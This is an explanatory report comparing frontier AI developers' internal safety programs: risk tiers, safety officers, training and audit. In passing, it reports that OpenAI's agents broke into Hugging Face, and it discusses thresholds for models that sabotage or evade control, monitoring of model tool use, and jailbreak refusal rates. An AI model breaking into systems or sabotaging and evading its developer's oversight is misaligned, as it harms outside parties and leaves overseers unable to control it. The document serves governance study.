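# Internal safety programs at frontier AI developers: risk tiers, safety officers, staff training and independent audit

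## What is a risk-tiered internal safety program?

A risk-tiered internal safety program is the set of rules, people and routines that an AI developer uses to try to match its safeguards to the danger of each model. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest current capability. The dangers are severe. A model might help a novice make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or act outside the limits its developer set. "Risk-tiered" means that the company recognizes several levels of danger and attaches a fixed set of safeguards or procedures to each. "Internal" means that the company runs the program itself, on its own staff and products.

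In a full program, the company sets controls scaled to the risk, designates an officer responsible for carrying them out, trains its staff in what the rules require of them, and has someone independent test whether the whole program works.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for auditors who work inside organizations, uses "control" broadly to mean any action that managers, directors or others take to manage risk and make the organization more likely to meet its goals. At a frontier developer, internal controls include an automatic filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens, a rule that only a few engineers may copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a form that a manager has to sign before a training run starts.

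### Two older templates

The four elements are older than the AI industry's interest in them. Under section 5318(h)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, every financial institution must run a program against money laundering and terrorist financing that has, at a minimum:

- (A) internal policies, procedures and controls;
- (B) a compliance officer;
- (C) ongoing training for employees;
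- (D) an independent audit function that tests the program.

Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013) listed the same four items a decade before any AI company published a comparable policy. A few lines below those items in the current text, Congress tells the Treasury to take into account, when setting minimum standards, that programs should be risk-based, with more attention and money going to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones.

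Under item (D), the Code of Federal Regulations' *Anti-money laundering program requirements for banks* lets either an outside party or the bank's own personnel do the independent testing. This is weaker than requiring an independent audit in the strict sense, which is a check against stated criteria by a party with no stake in the result. A bank's own employee only partly fits that description.

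The other template comes from criminal law. The U.S. Sentencing Commission writes the guidelines that federal judges consult when they sentence offenders, and its guidelines for organizations took effect on 1 November 1991, as Jackson and Grilli recount in *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*. A convicted company that had an effective compliance program can receive a lower culpability score, and with it a smaller fine. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) describes the purpose as an incentive for companies to police themselves. In §8B2.1 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the Commission sets seven minimum requirements for such a program:

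1. The company has standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime.
2. The board understands the program and oversees it. A senior executive has overall responsibility, and whoever runs the program day to day has adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees.
3. The company makes reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of misconduct out of positions of substantial authority.
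4. Directors, managers and employees receive training suited to their roles, as do outside agents where appropriate.
5. The company monitors and audits compliance, evaluates the program periodically, and gives staff a way to report wrongdoing without fear of retaliation.
6. Incentives and discipline back the program consistently.
7. After a crime comes to light, the company responds and repairs the program where it failed.

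The company must also assess its risk of crime periodically and adjust all seven to what it finds.

The Sentencing Commission's guideline, §8B2.1, also covers controls, an officer, training and audit, but its emphasis differs from the banking statute's. Congress requires a bank to have a compliance officer, while the Commission asks whether that person has the money, standing and access to do the job. Congress is stricter on audit because it requires independence, which §8B2.1 does not mention in its provision on monitoring and auditing. The Commission also requires a company to have designed, implemented and enforced its program so that it is "generally effective." The Commission states that a company may fail to prevent the offense for which it is being sentenced and still have had an effective program. The same caution applies to an AI developer after an accident, although the Commission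 treats repeated failures of a similar kind as grounds for doubt.

AI developers' programs resemble these lists in structure, although Anthropic modeled its tiers on biosafety, not banking. They also differ in substance. Both American templates aim to keep a firm within the law, but a developer whose model helps a stranger build a weapon may not have broken any law. A frontier developer therefore has to define much of the harm its program guards against, while a bank can rely on offenses the law already defines.

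### The three lines

Large companies usually divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, in which one group runs an activity, a second oversees its risks, and a third independently checks both. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces the model to the late 1990s or early 2000s and finds that it spread fastest after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. He cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals. Among respondents who had heard of the model, 75% said their organization followed it.

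For example, suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model. The researchers who built it are the first line. They test whether it can give someone with an undergraduate science degree real help towards a biological weapon. If it can, the model has crossed a capability threshold, which is a specified ability that moves it into a higher risk tier. That tier requires filters on dangerous questions and tighter security around the weights, which the researchers and the product team put in place.

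The second line is a risk team that had no part in building the model. It assesses whether the researchers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do, whether the filters can stop someone determined to get around them, and how much risk remains with the safeguards in place (the residual risk). If the work falls short, the team sends it back. A designated safety officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy, would normally belong to this line.

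The third line is internal audit, a unit that reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. The auditors check the records of this release, and perhaps of several earlier ones, to see whether the tests happened before or after the launch decision, whether the risk team saw the raw results or a summary the researchers had prepared, and whether anybody granted an exception. They report what they find to the board's audit committee, but they do not decide whether to release the model.

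The IIA stresses that the three lines are not a sequence and that all three roles operate at the same time. Under its rules, people in the second line are "never fully independent from management," whatever the reporting lines, because their advice forms part of management's decisions, so a safety officer who reports directly to the board is still not an auditor. Auditors stay independent by making no management decisions and by not vouching for work they were recently responsible for. An auditor who could veto launches would later be auditing her own decisions, so any power to stop a release has to lie with management or the board.

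In 2022, Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted the model. The big companies had internal audit departments, but these often neglected AI's risks to society. The labs usually had none. He proposed that the labs create an internal audit team or give at least one person the job, and that the big companies assign existing auditors to AI. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes the same three lines for providers of AI services and adds that the board's audit committee should check whether the lines work.

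It is uncertain whether they work, even in banking. Several of the criticisms Schuett collects concern the people involved. Companies have often rewarded first-line staff for putting profit ahead of caution. Risk teams work closely with these staff, absorb their attitudes, and may lack the skill to challenge them. They may also not realize that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Schuett also reports the criticism that extra layers create a false sense of security, quoting Davies and Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is." The lack of skill is probably a bigger problem in AI than in finance, because few people outside the team that trained a new model know it well enough to challenge that team.

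Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The existing evidence covers only internal audit, and some of it is weak. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Schuett still favors the model because he argues that some failures will go unnoticed without people whose main job is to look for safeguards that fail in practice. He acknowledges that his case rests on plausibility and that the result depends mostly on how a company implements the model.

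### Framework and program

Most of what the public knows about these programs comes from safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which severe risks they watch for, what they do about them and who decides. Anthropic (2023) introduced its own as "a series of technical and organizational protocols." The program consists of the people and routines that carry out such protocols. In the release example, the threshold and its filters are part of the framework, while the time the risk team had to review the results, whether a week or an afternoon, is part of the program.

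A company may publish a safety framework and assign nobody to carry it out, and a company with no framework may have careful staff who test everything. This matters when comparing developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found provisions on accountability in all of them. But METR defines that element as the intention to set up internal and external oversight, so the finding doesn't show whether the developers have done so.

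### How the frameworks spread

The idea came from outside the companies. METR says it introduced the concept in 2023, when it was ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic also credits the center with suggesting it. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on the U.S. government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each higher level brought stricter rules for storing a model and for letting people use it. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, on the second level. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet the safety rules for the level they had reached. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's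 RSP v3.0*, the original policy also provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer.

Anthropic acknowledged that the biosafety comparison fails at the higher levels, because laboratories can study existing pathogens before writing rules for them, while the higher AI levels describe systems that nobody has built. Anthropic called this "building the airplane while flying it." It defined only the current level and the next, and committed to defining the fourth level before training any model at the third.

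At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. The signatories also agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work (text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), so the commitment covers the internal program as well as the published document. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

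Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. The National Law Review lists its four layers as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The layers do not include staff training or a designated officer.

Meanwhile, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from version 3.0 of the original framework, dated 24 February 2026. It argued that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than keeping a promise the company would not honor. They also note that the earlier versions had an escape clause, so the commitment had always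 been conditional.

### Existence and power

Whether each of the four elements exists is a separate question from whether it has power. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the strongest promise in its policy but still had a framework and an officer, so checking only whether those existed would have shown no change.

It is easier to establish that an element of a safety program exists than that it has power. Published frameworks, job titles and audit announcements are some evidence of existence, though they are better evidence for controls and officers than for training, which happens out of public view. Power becomes visible when an element conflicts with something the company wants. An officer has power if a launch slips because she objected, and an audit has power if managers fix the problems it found even when the fixes are expensive. Section 8B2.1's three conditions of resources, authority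 and access to the board provide a rough test of the officer's power.

American courts have long experience of compliance programs that exist but do little. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quick Facts* for fiscal year 2025 cover 36 organizations sentenced under the guidelines' main fine provisions, and only one had an effective compliance program. The sample is skewed, since every organization in it was convicted and one with a working program would be less likely to be. Even so, the incentive to have a program had by then existed for more than thirty years. A court can demand a company's records before deciding whether its program was real, but outsiders judging a frontier developer mostly have to rely on what the company publishes and what comes out when something goes wrong.

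## How do developers sort risks into tiers, and what changes at each tier?

Frontier developers assign a model to a tier by what it could do without safeguards. A model that could help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent belongs in a higher tier even if its filters block every question about nerve agents. Developers judge separately whether the filters are good enough.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two judgments fit together. Suppose a model without safeguards would bring a 1% chance per year of severe misuse, and safeguards would stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The residual risk is 1% × (1 − 0.90) = 0.1% a year. If the developer then trains a stronger model whose risk without safeguards is 5% a year, the old safeguards would leave a residual risk of 0.5%. To get back to 0.1%, the developer needs safeguards that stop a share *s* of attacks, where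 5% × (1 − *s*) = 0.1%, so *s* = 98%. Because the risk without safeguards has risen fivefold, the share of attacks that get through has to fall fivefold, from 10% to 2%.

Real developers describe the rise in danger with a written capability threshold, since they do not have these percentages. They then argue about whether the safeguards have kept up with the danger.

### The thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed the Low and Medium tiers in April 2025 because they had played no part in its work.

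Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two risk tiers. Critical Capability Levels mark a heightened risk of severe harm. Tracked Capability Levels, added in April 2026, mark a risk of significant but not severe harm.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, lists four thresholds, each with its own safeguards. It has no tiers that apply across all risks.

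| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with a basic technical background; separately, a substitute for scarce world-class experts in making novel weapons | High: helps a novice make a known agent. Critical: helps an expert make a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole engineering cycle without a human | Tracked: material risk of an attack with significant harm. Critical: extra expected harm at severe scale. Both concern actors with low to medium resources, and both include nuclear and radiological weapons |
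| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of flaws. Critical: does so across many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new attack strategies | Critical: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | High: equals a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research | Critical: progress accelerates substantially; separately, full automation of any research team |
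| Misaligned models | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | No tier | Tracked: enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the developer cannot rule out loss of control |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | No tier | Critical, marked as exploratory |

Most of these thresholds depend on a comparison, because a model "helps" only relative to what people could do without it. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one using the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline makes gradual gains count toward the threshold. If a developer compared each model only with the previous one, every gain might look small and no model would ever cross the threshold.

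Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds most precisely for AI research. OpenAI's Critical tier begins with either a superhuman research agent or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic defines doubling as two ordinary years of progress in one year, so if computing power and algorithms together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubled progress multiplies it by 81. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were merely keeping progress steady while other sources of progress dried up.

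### Who decides that a model has crossed

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model is near a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts. Test scores alone don't determine its decision. The group also recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

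At Anthropic, internal experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision, which Anthropic sends to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to help oversee the company.

Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds slightly below each Critical level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it can reach that level between rounds of testing. An alert leads to a response plan, which usually adds safeguards, but Google DeepMind may instead move the alert threshold if it judges the model to be still far from the Critical level. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to accept the remaining risk to "the appropriate governance function," which it does not name in the framework.

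### Tiers that change technical safeguards

When a model can help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers), special access for trusted users with legitimate needs, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security for the model's weights. For models that reach the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

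Anthropic recommends much more for all frontier developers than it promises to do alone, and writes that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. At the novel-weapons threshold, the recommendations probably mean security near the fourth level of a scale, published by the research organization RAND, that grades defenses by the strength of the attacker they can resist.

Google DeepMind uses the same scale. It recommends level "2+" for models that could give dangerous help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This level may involve background checks, teams that watch for insider threats and round-the-clock incident response. It recommends level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and level 4 for those that fully automate it, though it says the whole field must adopt level 4 together. Google DeepMind may accept a lower level if its security matches what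 other developers apply to similar models.

The tiers also differ in when safeguards begin. At Google DeepMind, a model that crosses a misuse threshold needs safeguards against misuse before external release, but not before staff use it. Models that can automate research also need safeguards before high-risk internal use. OpenAI requires security controls during the development of a High model and safeguards against misuse before its release. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. If it has not yet specified what would meet a Critical standard, its rule is to "halt further development."

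### Tiers that change procedure

Some thresholds change who must review the risk or how the developer must justify it, without requiring changes to the model. Google DeepMind assesses residual risk at both its Tracked and Critical levels, but staff must also write a safety case at the Critical levels, giving an argument that a reviewer can check for why the remaining risk is acceptable. If an Anthropic model crosses the AI-research threshold and the public Risk Report omits information that matters, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version.

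Anthropic's other procedural trigger is the use of marginal risk analysis, which estimates how much danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Suppose again that a new model would bring a 5% yearly chance of severe misuse without safeguards. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers can use that one, so releasing the new model with safeguards that stop only 90% of attacks may add almost nothing to the danger. When this analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, which the chief executive and the officer could otherwise approve on their own.

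This reasoning is sound when one company uses it but dangerous when several do, since each can point to the others. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after confirming that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if doing so does not meaningfully raise overall risk, OpenAI publicly admits the change, and its own safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind treats rivals' models as one factor in its ordinary assessment and requires no extra approval. Anthropic's version is the hardest to use quietly inside the company because people outside management have to agree, while OpenAI's is the hardest to use without the public knowing because it has to disclose the change.

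### Anthropic's move from levels to arguments

In the changelog to its policy, Anthropic records how it gave up, in stages, the fixed list of controls for each AI Safety Level.

In October 2024, Anthropic redefined AI Safety Levels as sets of safeguards, where the term had previously covered models too. It also began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than relying on tests chosen in advance. It removed some specific numbers, including a rule to spend 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities and a sixfold safety margin. In March 2025, it dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level, because capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels."

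Version 3.0, in February 2026, completed the change. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for protections it has in place today. It found listing controls for future models "overly rigid," so it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make instead. For example, if a model might sabotage its developer's work, the argument could rest on evidence that the model cannot sabotage anything unnoticed, monitoring of its actions, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive.

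A company can adapt a safety argument to a new model, whereas a checklist can go out of date. But someone has to judge whether the argument is good, which is harder for an outsider than telling whether a company has followed a checklist. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's," and thinks that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. The other two companies have also moved toward safety arguments. Google DeepMind already requires safety cases at its Critical levels, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, lists safety cases among the company's new processes, along with safety reviews before a model moves from sandboxed research to internal use and from internal use to release.

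### Two determinations from September 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had Critical capability, making it the first model the company had placed in that tier.

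A model reaches that tier if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that took over the host computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several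 flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

The tier changed how OpenAI handled the model inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all its tool use with staff on call to stop a task, and an alignment test the model had to pass before wider internal use. OpenAI paused work that did not comply. At first, it gave only a small group of outside testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

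It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt development. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused certain training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. In the same announcement it declared the safeguards sufficient for release, so Astra was never publicly classed as Critical while still waiting for protection. OpenAI said safeguards at this tier must cover misuse by attackers and unauthorized action by the model itself, but set no measurable minimum for either. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way, and two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the two conditions in the 2025 text.

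Also in September, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not at CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. A model reaches CB-2 if it would let a well-funded team do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and if the resulting weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold that May.

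The two findings differ less in practice than their labels might lead readers to expect. At CB-1, Opus 5.5 needs the ASL-3 protections. At CB-2, Anthropic's plan would have extended protections at least that strong to more uses and added advice to policymakers on spotting the most worrying threats early. Anthropic includes the much larger step, security against far stronger attackers, only in its recommendations for the whole industry.

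### Are the thresholds too vague to bind anyone?

Words like "significantly," "many" and "meaningful" in a company's risk thresholds leave it room to conclude that a model has not crossed them. In the Astra case, OpenAI's threshold refers to many hardened critical systems, but the evidence the company published on 1 September came mainly from browser software and one operating system. OpenAI took the cautious view that this was enough to meet the threshold, and delayed parts of its most important product. A company under more pressure could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same results without breaking any rule.

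Developers reply that precise tests become outdated. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench supports the point. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a certain score on ExploitBench, it would have been relying on a test that had become too easy for Astra and whose answers might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI instead described Critical in words in April 2025, and that description was still usable sixteen months later.

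Numerical thresholds still require judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a factor of two, yet the company has revised it twice since February 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize." OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

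So the reply works for capability thresholds, but much less well for how good the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI gives no level of assurance that its safeguards must reach. OpenAI asks that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google DeepMind asks that the risk be "acceptable," and Anthropic asks that a developer make "a strong argument." A ceiling on residual risk, such as 0.1% a year, would not go out of date when a new model appeared. It would be hard to apply, because nobody has good data on how often people would succeed in severe misuse, but a company that set a ceiling would at least have to show its estimate of the risk.

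OpenAI published one pair of figures that suggests what such a calculation would need. In its tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold cut. If real attackers behaved like the test set and refusals were the only safeguard, residual risk would not rise unless Astra was more than about five times as dangerous as GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither assumption is true, because real attackers adapt and OpenAI also screens requests with separate classifiers. OpenAI has published no estimate of how much more dangerous Astra is.

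## Who is the designated safety officer, and what can that person stop?

None of the three frameworks compared above sets a maximum level of risk that may remain after safeguards. Someone at the company therefore has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and that judgment is more reliable if the person can say no without being penalized.

The U.S. sentencing guideline for compliance programs asks whether the person in charge has resources, authority and access to the board. Six narrower questions make it easier to assess a particular post:

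1. Who appoints and removes the officer? If the chief executive can do both alone, a refusal may cost the officer the job.
2. Whom does the officer report to? From three levels down, a warning has to get past managers who may want the launch.
3. What information does the officer see? Raw test results are harder to soften than a summary by the people who built the model.
4. What budget does the officer control? Without testers of their own, officers depend on the teams they are judging.
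5. Can the officer block a decision, or only advise against it?
6. Does the officer have other duties that conflict with this one, such as running research or meeting a product deadline?

A safety officer's veto offers little protection if the chief executive can quickly replace the officer, so what the officer can block and who can remove them matter most in combination.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

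In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Officer as a member of staff responsible for implementing the policy, and lists six duties:

- proposing updates to the policy as needed;
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
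- overseeing the policy's implementation, including the allocation of enough resources;
- receiving and addressing reports of possible noncompliance;
- making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The officer has good access to information. Before approving a Risk Report, the officer and the chief executive receive the draft, colleagues' criticisms of it and any outside feedback. Staff can also report breaches to the officer, among others.

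Whoever interprets the policy can decide whether the company has broken its own rules. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that staff had replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of model autonomy with tasks they considered better. The policy was ambiguous, and on one reading they should have amended it before changing the tasks.

A bigger question of interpretation came up in November 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told the U.S. securities regulator on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though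 it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The difference matters because Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in any case. If it doesn't, the officer, who is responsible for interpreting the policy, has to decide whether a threshold met on the strength of future models triggers the rule today.

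Under version 3.4, the officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide alone that a report's public version is "significantly redacted". Once a model has crossed the threshold, that decision triggers an outside review, so the officer can force one that the chief executive doesn't want. This power is better suited to exposing a bad decision than to preventing one, because Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days but has no rule that a launch must wait for them.

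Anthropic makes the officer responsible for overseeing resources but does not publish the budget or number of staff. A 2024 Anthropic job advertisement for a risk manager listed duties that included running "fire drills" on the policy's procedures and helping the officer brief the executive team.

The policy does not specify who appoints the officer, who can remove them or whom they report to. It does require complaints about the officer's conduct to go to at least one board member.

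It also does not name the person. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Both are co-founders of Anthropic; Kaplan was its chief science officer, and McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists the "CSO" among those with a veto under version 3.0, which fits with Kaplan still being the officer in early 2026. In a November 2026 post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that he leads "much of our safety work" but did not claim the title. Kaplan is the last holder named in these accounts, and it is unclear whether he still has the job.

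Both men had other duties that conflicted with this one. A chief science officer has a professional stake in the models he is asked to hold back. A founder is much harder for a chief executive to intimidate than a hired compliance manager, but also has far more to lose if a launch slips. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, at an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Kaplan may therefore have been fairly independent of the chief executive but not of the company.

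### OpenAI's Head of Preparedness and Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI splits the work between a manager who runs the program and a group that gives formal advice. The Head of Preparedness leads the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, according to a job listing described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The head works in the Safety Systems team. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Calls for a Head of Preparedness at OpenAI* describes that team as responsible for developing and deploying the most capable models responsibly. The head's team is therefore responsible for releasing models as well as making them safe.

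Turnover has been high at OpenAI. The company announced its preparedness team in 2023. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness* reports that less than a year later it moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning, and that other safety executives left or took on different work. On 27 December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advertised the post again. Fortune (2025) reported pay of $555,000 a year plus equity and quoted his warning that it would be "a stressful job."

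Altman appointed Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked at Anthropic, as OpenAI's Head of Preparedness on 3 February 2026, according to VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness*. The post had been open for at least five weeks. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity that month, which left the new head very little time to form a view of the safeguards.

The salary suggests that OpenAI takes the post seriously, but it doesn't show how much power the head has, since OpenAI could pay that much and still ignore the head's advice. The equity creates a common conflict of interest because it is likely to gain value when launches go well.

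Much of the head's influence probably comes from the evidence the preparedness team compiles. For GPT-5, the team compiled a report on the model's safeguards and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compared the frameworks in force in 2025. The group sees threat models as well as reports on capabilities and safeguards, and it can consult independent experts. But it can only make recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership may reject.

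OpenAI lets employees read summaries of the group's test results and recommendations, within the limits of confidentiality, so they could notice if a launch went ahead against the group's advice. This makes it harder for the leadership to overrule the group quietly.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind assigned approval of response plans to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" its Trust & Compliance Council. Because of the "and/or," one council's approval might have been enough even if another objected. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviewed how the company was carrying out the framework. The 2026 framework is even vaguer. It refers to an unnamed "appropriate governance function," so an outsider can't apply any of the six tests to it.

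According to the Future of Life Institute, a team at Meta assesses a model's residual risk, and research and product teams review the results, with a multidisciplinary group joining when needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or stops it. Meta's 2025 framework gives this leadership team real power to block a release, but the Institute could not tell who would sit on it. If its members also run the product business, the people judging the risk would be those with the strongest reason to launch.

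xAI designates "risk owners," who are responsible for reducing the particular risks assigned to them. Staff with a question about, say, cyberattacks should at least know whom to ask. But in xAI's August 2025 framework the Institute found no body that oversees the owners and no explicit account of how the company decides on a release. xAI wrote that the expected benefits of deploying a model may outweigh the risks a particular benchmark identifies. It did not state who would do the weighing.

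### The day before a launch

Suppose that on the evening before a launch, testers find that a reworded question about nerve agents gets past the filters one time in twenty. The officer wants two weeks to fix it, but the chief executive wants to launch in the morning.

Anthropic's safety officer seems to have a veto. The company gives the chief executive and the officer together the "ultimate determination" on a risk assessment and on any plans to develop or deploy that depend on it. It also lists approving relevant deployments among the officer's duties. This most naturally means that both must agree, so the officer could stop a launch by objecting, but Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly. It has no rule for a deadlock, and it requires approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with rivals' models. A launch could also fall between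 two Risk Reports, since Anthropic does not write one for each model. The officer's veto would then rest on the duty to approve "relevant" decisions, and Anthropic does not define which decisions are relevant.

If the chief executive launched the model anyway, any employee could report a breach of the policy. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to notify the board promptly if it substantiates the report and finds a material safety risk, but the model would already be in use by then. The board had a better chance to step in under an earlier version of the policy, 2.2, which sent the decision to the board and the Trust before the company moved forward, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. In version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer share their decision promptly after approving the Risk Report.

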